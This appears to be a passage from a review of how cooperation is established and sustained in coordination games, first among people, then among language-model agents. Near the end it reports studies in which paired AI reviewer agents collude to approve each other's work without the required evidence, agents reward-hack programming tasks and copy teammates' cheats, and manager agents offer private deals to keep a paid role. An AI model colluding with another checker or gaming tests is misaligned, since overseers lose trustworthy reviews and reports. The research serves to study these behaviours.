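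Brandts and Cooper think the bonus served mainly as a signal. Most people probably understood that everyone would gain from high effort, but they did not know when the others would try it. The public announcement of a higher bonus gave them all the same moment to try. This would explain why small increases worked as well as large ones, and why even nominal incentives worked for Hamman and colleagues. But the end of an incentive is also public, and if people take it as a sign that others will now reduce their effort, it can undo what the announcement achieved.

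Brandts and Cooper report that groups recover much less often if members see only the lowest effort, because members can't tell whether one person held back or everyone did. They also can't see when someone is trying to lead by example.

In another game, cooperation did survive the complete removal of a temporary measure. Masiliūnas (2017), in *Overcoming Coordination Failure in a Critical Mass Game*, had groups of six choose between a safe action that paid 60 and a risky one that paid 100 if enough members took it and 5 otherwise. The participation requirement was high at first, and every group settled on the safe action. Masiliūnas then lowered the requirement and later restored it. Players could pay to show others what they had chosen. Half of the groups switched to the risky action when this was cheap, and none did when it was expensive. All the groups that switched kept choosing the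 risky action after the original requirement returned.

The risky action in this game is worthwhile on average if the chance that enough others join is above 58%, whereas full effort in the game with a bonus of 6 requires a chance above 83%. Human groups may therefore keep cooperating more easily when the original game has a lower threshold, but no experiment described here varied the threshold while holding everything else fixed.

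### Starting small

Since pairs cooperate easily, a planner can start with a pair and add people. Weber tested this with groups that grew from 2 to 12 members over 22 rounds, mostly one person at a time, on a schedule everyone knew. In nine groups, newcomers had seen the group's lowest effort in each earlier round, and in three they knew nothing of the group's past. Five more groups had 12 members from the start.

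| Type of group | Number of groups | Lowest effort above 1 in fourth round with 12 members |
|---|---|---|
| 12 members from the start | 5 | 1 |
| Grown, newcomers saw the history | 9 | 5 |
| Grown, newcomers did not see the history | 3 | 0 |

The one successful group that had started with 12 members later fell to the bottom level too. Three of the groups whose newcomers saw the history stayed at the top level as they grew to 12 members. Growth therefore made it possible for large groups to stay at the top level, which they almost never manage otherwise, but it still failed in four of nine cases.

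Most drops in a group's lowest effort (24 of 34) coincided with an increase in group size. One group came to expect its lowest effort to fall by one level whenever someone joined, and members adjusted their choices accordingly. Adding members gradually can therefore lead people to expect effort to decline gradually too.

In a follow-up that Weber describes, four participants acted as managers and decided when to add members to their groups. All four added them too quickly at first. Two started again, added members more slowly and ended with groups of 12 at levels 6 and 7. Waiting for evidence of stable cooperation before each addition may therefore work better than a fixed schedule.

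These experiments do not show how to rescue a large group that is already failing, though a planner might break it up and rebuild it. In Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017), *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, players could leave their group or merge it with another, and larger groups could earn more. Large groups with efficient outcomes eventually prevailed in most communities. They grew from small groups whose members kept making the maximum effort and did not overreact to occasional dips.

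### Raising the stakes gradually

A planner can also keep the group the same size and increase what its members risk. *One Step at a Time* (Ye, Zheng, Nikolov and Asher, 2020) compared three schedules in a game where a project succeeded only if everyone contributed. Some groups faced high stakes from the start, some jumped from low to high stakes, and some moved up slowly. The groups that moved up slowly coordinated best once the stakes were high.

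When stakes are low, people lose less if an attempt to cooperate fails, so they can risk finding out whether the others will cooperate, as in a low-stakes cooperative phase for artificial agents. But low stakes do not reduce the trust that cooperation requires. If every payoff in Brandts and Cooper's game were a tenth as large, an employee would still need a 5/6 chance that the others would follow.

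### Talking and leading after a failure

In Brandts and Cooper (2005), *It's What You Say Not What You Pay*, groups of employees first played ten rounds at a bonus of 6. By the end of those rounds, the lowest effort was 0 in 77 of 86 groups. A fifth participant then took over as manager, except in a few groups where a computer was manager throughout. The human managers set the bonus for the remaining rounds. Some could also send written messages to the employees, and some could receive replies as well. Employees saw only the lowest effort, so they could not lead each other by example.

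Groups whose managers could send messages did better than those whose managers could only change the bonus, and groups did better still when employees could send messages too. The most effective types of message raised managers' profits by more than 30% on average, while raising the bonus slightly reduced profits because it cost more than the extra effort brought in. The best managers asked explicitly for high effort, pointed out that everyone would gain from it and told employees that they were well paid. Telling employees they were well paid helped even when it was untrue, but a planner who needs to be believed again should not make false claims. Employees' most useful replies suggested what the manager should tell the others.

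A more limited kind of leadership failed in the experiment by Dong and colleagues. After ten rounds at a bonus of 6, they gave 30 groups a randomly chosen leader who could either suggest an effort level or publicly choose first. In 27 of these groups, the lowest effort was 0 before the leader was introduced. Average effort in those 27 rose to 14.3 in the next round, but the lowest effort in each was still 0 by round 20. When groups had a leader from the start, about 30–40% avoided falling to the lowest effort level.

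Some leaders did not dare to choose high effort, and a sizeable minority of followers chose 0 whatever the leader did. One such follower makes everyone else's effort worthless. Unlike these leaders, Brandts and Cooper's managers could explain their plan in their own words and set bonuses. The bonuses averaged about 10, which lowered the trust required in each colleague from 94% to 79%.

### How fines can change people's motives

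Fines can weaken motives that would otherwise support cooperation. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, six of which began to fine parents who collected their children late. Lateness in those six roughly doubled and stayed high after the fine ended, perhaps because parents now saw lateness as a service they could buy. People who can fine each other may also punish cooperators. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran the same public goods game with participants from 16 places. In some places, participants often fined people who had contributed more than themselves, and fines raised cooperation less where this was common. Gächter and Herrmann (2011) found the same problem in urban and rural Russia, where the chance to punish did not raise cooperation. But the harm depends on the setting. Dong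 and colleagues cite an experiment in which letting players fine each other made a minimum-effort game more efficient.

### What could carry over to artificial learners

The benefit of starting small does not depend on human motives. Suppose an agent averages its partners' past behaviour, starting with 50% trust and giving the latest round a weight of 0.1. In Weber's game, full effort becomes its best choice after one round of cooperation in a pair, six rounds in a group of three and 20 in a group of 12. If the group grows slowly, the agent's trust can therefore rise fast enough to keep full effort its best choice. A newcomer with 50% trust and no knowledge of the past would choose the bottom level on joining. Most of Weber's uninformed newcomers also chose less than the top level in their first round, though not necessarily the bottom one. The planner would have to train newcomers on the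 group's history or let them watch the group for long enough before they join.

Simple learners probably would not respond to a small bonus as people did. Brandts and Cooper fitted a standard learning model to the first part of their data, then simulated the bonus increase 1,000 times at each bonus level. The simulated employees raised their effort slightly in round 11 and lost most of that gain in round 12, and their effort kept falling after that. People who chose 0 in round 11 chose 14.2 on average in round 12, while simulated employees who chose 0 went on to choose 2.6. The model included some agents that looked one round ahead, but tripling their share did not prevent the decline, because too few of the other agents followed when one tried to lead.

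Masiliūnas reached a similar conclusion with a different learning model. The model could predict which groups would recover only if the simulated players were farsighted, risk-seeking or prosocial. More farsighted human players were more likely to make the first move when showing their choices cost little, while attitudes to risk and to other people's payoffs had no significant effect. A designer could give artificial agents any of these traits. A planner who cannot change the agents could instead pay each one for its own effort. In Brandts and Cooper's game, a payment of just over 5 per unit of effort makes full effort the best choice whatever the others do, but it costs slightly more than 200 per agent per round once everyone makes full effort.

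A learner that responds only to rewards does not interpret a fine as a price or punish cooperators out of resentment. It may still punish them by mistake while it is learning, as Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents did. A manager's appeal also has no effect on such a learner unless the learner has already connected the message with what others do next.

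## Penalties and other mechanisms among language-model agents

Unlike a simple learner, a language model has tendencies from its training and can respond to a description of a fine before ever incurring one. Its weights usually stay fixed during play, so it learns about its partners only from the record of earlier rounds in its prompt. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026), which has language models play a stag hunt, notes that standard theories of equilibrium selection do not establish that language models update their beliefs as the agents in those theories do.

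### Habits from training

The names of the actions can affect language models' choices more than the payoffs do. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), the larger models almost always cooperated when the actions were labelled Cooperate and Defect, whatever the payoffs. When the labels were changed to Circle and Square, all four models switched to an erratic mixture of the two actions.

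Some models also keep cooperating when doing so leaves them worse off. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) placed one model with five scripted partners whose behaviour made every contribution a loss. None of the five models tested stopped contributing altogether, and two kept contributing after the outcome was settled. A planner therefore has to compare such agents with and without an incentive to tell whether it worked.

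These habits vary widely between models. *When Agents Lie* (2026) reports that in Weakest Link, a minimum-effort game, groups of Claude Opus 4.6 always earned 5.00 per agent, while Llama 4 Maverick averaged 2.44 and GPT-5.2 averaged 0.62.

### Six games told as stories

*GT-HarmBench* is the largest test of mechanisms on language models. It uses 1,535 stories that GPT-5.1 wrote from entries in a database of AI risks, each with the structure of one of six games. In one story, a defence minister decides whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. A model reads each side's story separately and recommends an action for that side. The table shows how often each of 15 models, without any mechanism, gave the two recommendations that produced the highest total payoff.

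| Game | Stories | Average | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 490 | 47% | 2%, 98% |
| Chicken | 379 | 77% | 36%, 92% |
| Stag hunt | 317 | 57% | 20%, 85% |
| Coordination (any match is equally good) | 180 | 80% | 50%, 92% |
| Battle of the sexes (each side prefers a different match) | 141 | 47% | 23%, 68% |
| No conflict (one action is best for everyone) | 28 | 100% | 96%, 100% |

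In the stag hunt, the models reached one of the two equilibria in 76% of stories. Both sides cooperated in 57% of stories, which leaves 19% in which both played safe. In most of the remaining 24%, the same model advised one side to cooperate and the other to play safe. Pairing different models lowered the success rate by another 7 percentage points.

Much of this behaviour depends on the story that accompanies the game. Claude 4.5 Opus reached mutual cooperation in 98% of the prisoner's dilemmas with a story, but in none when it saw only the payoffs. In the stag hunt, removing the story raised Claude's success rate from 70% to 90% but lowered Llama 3.3 70B's from 84% to 22%.

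### Five mechanisms described in a prompt

The researchers then added a paragraph about a mechanism to each story. They wrote it in four styles: conversational, formal, moral, and one that stressed the other party's reliability. This made 20 versions, each naming the action that belongs to the socially best outcome. They tested every version on all the stories with six models. The last column of the table gives the change in how often the models reached an equilibrium of the original game.

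| Mechanism | Content of the added paragraph | Change in equilibrium play, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Message | The other party intends to take the named action | +8 |
| Contract | A contract binds the other party to the named action | +10 |
| Mediator | A respected mediator recommends the named action to you | −2 |
| Penalty | Both parties have signed a contract, and you will pay a penalty if you do not take the named action | −2 |
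| Payment | The other party will pay you for taking the named action | −5 |

All five mechanisms improved outcomes on average. Without a mechanism, the six models reached the socially best outcome in 62% of stories. Contracts raised that share by 3 percentage points and the mediator raised it by 31, with penalties, payments and messages in between. Equilibrium play fell slightly under penalties, but this is not a sign of poor reasoning, because a large enough penalty makes cooperation the better choice in a prisoner's dilemma.

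Contracts and messages made outcomes worse in chicken. The share of stories in which neither side gave way rose from 6% to 38% with contracts and to 26% with messages. Both mechanisms raise a model's trust in the other player without changing its payoffs, which helps in a stag hunt but not in chicken. Each side read that the other would give way, so both often went straight. A contract that bound both parties would have prevented this, so the result is due more to the one-sided wording than to a weakness of contracts in general.

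The mechanisms helped some models much more than others. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 31 percentage points from a start of 46%, and Qwen3 30B gained 26 from a start of 33%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 79% to 91%. The reported gain for GPT-5 Mini is only 4 points, but the paper's other figures for that model, 67% without a mechanism and 84% with one, imply a gain of 17.

The mediator's lead is hard to interpret because its paragraph recommends the action that the benchmark scores as correct, so a model that follows any advice that sounds reasonable would do well. The conversational version of the payment paragraph also states that the named action is now more profitable than any alternative, so the model doesn't have to work this out. The penalty is described as "significant" but its size isn't given, so it is impossible to find the smallest penalty that works or to compare its cost with that of a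 payment.

More importantly, each model answers once and never incurs the penalty or sees what its partner did. The benchmark tests how a model responds to a description of a rule, and a population that learns under the rule may behave differently. In *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), 100 language-model workers chose their hours, saw the results and adjusted, while a planner changed their taxes once per simulated year. The workers needed about 120 steps to adapt to a new tax. The planner achieved 62% of the best possible welfare with 8 steps per year and 90% with 128. The runs with longer years were also longer overall, which may account for part of the difference.

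Contracts and penalties also apply only to behavior that somebody can observe. In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) added a hidden choice between high and low effort to the prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts of *GT-HarmBench*. Where contracts could not cover effort, agents that also valued the group's total payoff did better than selfish ones, even under the best available contract. The paper also proves that no contract can close this gap for selfish agents, but the proof assumes most of that conclusion by supposing that in some situations no contract makes the best outcome an equilibrium.

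### Penalties that agents pay

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), punished agents lost tokens. Five agents played a public goods game for 20 rounds. Each received 20 tokens per round and got back 0.32 for every token it contributed. One agent, the manager, saw all the contributions and could spend up to 10 tokens per round on punishment and 10 on rewards. Each token spent lowered or raised the target's payoff by 3. An agent gained 13.6 by keeping all 20 tokens instead of contributing them, so the manager had to spend 5 tokens to cancel that gain and could do so for two agents per round. The manager paid for this out of its own earnings, as the punishing agents of Dasgupta and Musolesi did.

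Grok 3 agents contributed in 16% of cases without a manager and in 100% with one. For Qwen Plus, the share rose from 0% to between 56% and 76%, depending on how the group got its manager. But only agents in the groups with managers could send each other messages. In a separate experiment, messaging without a manager raised Grok's share from 4.5% to 95% and Qwen's to 62%, so punishment may have added little.

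A fairer comparison comes from groups that mixed five different models and could always communicate. With an elected manager, agents contributed in 99–100% of cases. Without one, the share was 9 to 19.5 percentage points lower in the five mixtures that included Qwen, and half a point lower in the one that did not. In groups with both Qwen and Grok, both models drifted towards contributing nothing by the last round. Enforcement seems to matter mainly when a group has more than one persistent defector, since four Claude agents kept a single Qwen agent contributing almost throughout. Any contribution above zero counts as cooperation in these figures.

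Giving an agent the power to punish creates problems. When the job of manager, the agent with this power, paid 5 tokens per round, most models started offering other agents private deals to win or keep it.

Seyedin and colleagues compared separate groups and did not test whether a cooperating group keeps cooperating after its manager is removed. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) tests what happens when punishment stops, but its ten agents follow simple rules and are not language models. Their cooperation declined rapidly after punishment ended.

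### Retaliation and forgiveness over several rounds

Language models can also punish each other through their ordinary moves. In Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, two Gemini agents each chose a quantity for about ten rounds. An agent's payoff was its own quantity multiplied by 15 minus the total, so choosing a larger quantity hurt the other agent. In equilibrium, both choose 5 and each earns 25. If both choose 3.75, each earns 28.1, but, as in a prisoner's dilemma, either could earn more by deviating, in this case 31.6 by switching alone to 5.625.

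1. Both agents started at 5. One dropped to 4 in the second round, the other followed, and by round 5 both had settled at 3.75.
2. In round 6, the researchers forced one agent to choose 5.625. The other retaliated by choosing 5.
3. In round 7, the researchers forced the first agent down to 2.5, as a conciliatory move. The other returned to 3.75.
4. Near the end, cooperation weakened. One agent chose 4.5 in round 9, and the last round brought a choice of 5.25, the best reply to 4.5.

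The retaliation made betrayal unprofitable. An agent that chooses 5.625 while its partner chooses 5 earns 24.6, less than the 28.1 it would have earned by continuing to cooperate. The other agent lost almost nothing by retaliating, since 5 is close to its best reply to 5.625. Unlike a grim-trigger player, the retaliating agent forgave its partner after one concession, so a single mistake need not end cooperation for good.

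The prompt may explain much of this. Agents moved to the worse equilibrium when Yao and colleagues asked them to maximise only the current round's payoff. The prompt that produced cooperation in a related bidding game told agents that everyone gains from low bids, and that they should match a cooperative opponent and punish one that exploits them. In larger groups, cooperation also required agents to see each other's individual choices. When they saw only the total, they behaved erratically.

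Results from other repeated games are less encouraging. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) also found that cooperation collapsed in the final rounds of ten-round games. In *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), agents mostly cooperated less in repeated games than in games played once. A longer record of past play can also change how much models cooperate, which researchers call the "memory curse". *Coopshift* (2026) finds that the training that turns a raw model into an assistant strengthens this effect.

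### After the arranged period ends

No published experiment seems to have led language models to cooperate temporarily in a stag hunt, then restored the original conditions and measured how much cooperation remained. Zarov and colleagues tested their model in a stag hunt, but they had trained it on other team tasks.

In the closest test, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026, *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*) had language models play ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of ten. Up to two members of each group were programs that always contributed everything. Without these programs, contributions typically started at about 55% of an agent's wealth and then declined. One program almost stopped the decline, and two reversed it. Each language model then played one round with nine strangers and no programs, keeping only a summary of its beliefs.

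Agents that had played beside the programs contributed no more in this last round than the others. The one exception was GPT-4.1, which contributed more if its group had included two programs and everyone's contributions had been public. The agents' stated expectations during the first ten rounds also suggest that the programs did little to build trust. Agents underestimated the others' contributions by more when the group included two programs than when it included none.

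This result provides little evidence about stag hunts, because each contributed token returned only 0.3 to the agent that contributed it, whatever the strangers did. The test also changed the agents' partners, their memory and the length of the game at once, and any of these changes could have made the last round seem like a different situation to them.

Agents' behavior can persist when they keep their memory and their partner. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied pairs of agents that checked each other's work. With a reward in place, the agents learned to approve each other's work without the evidence the rules required. Cahyono saved each pair's history at that point and resumed it under different conditions. The table shows how often both agents still broke the rule, for 15 pairs per model.

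| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward continues, with an unexplained penalty | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Reward continues, with a penalty and an explanation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The conduct was harmful, but the experiment did test what happens when a payment stops, and most of the effect persisted. The agents' records of earlier episodes sustained it. A planner that wants cooperation to last should therefore probably let agents keep their record of the cooperative phase, though it may have to erase the record to end a bad habit.

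The unexplained penalty was a weak test of penalties because its 10-point deduction only cancelled the 10 points earned by a correct approval, so approving sound work and rejecting it both earned nothing. The explanation made a clear difference for GPT-6-Luna, which suggests that some models respond more to a stated reason than to a lower score.

Agents can also learn habits from a record of what others did. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Rejecting the cheat gave little protection. When a reviewer rejected nearly every cheat but left it visible in the shared record, 59 of 172 agents still cheated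 after seeing one.
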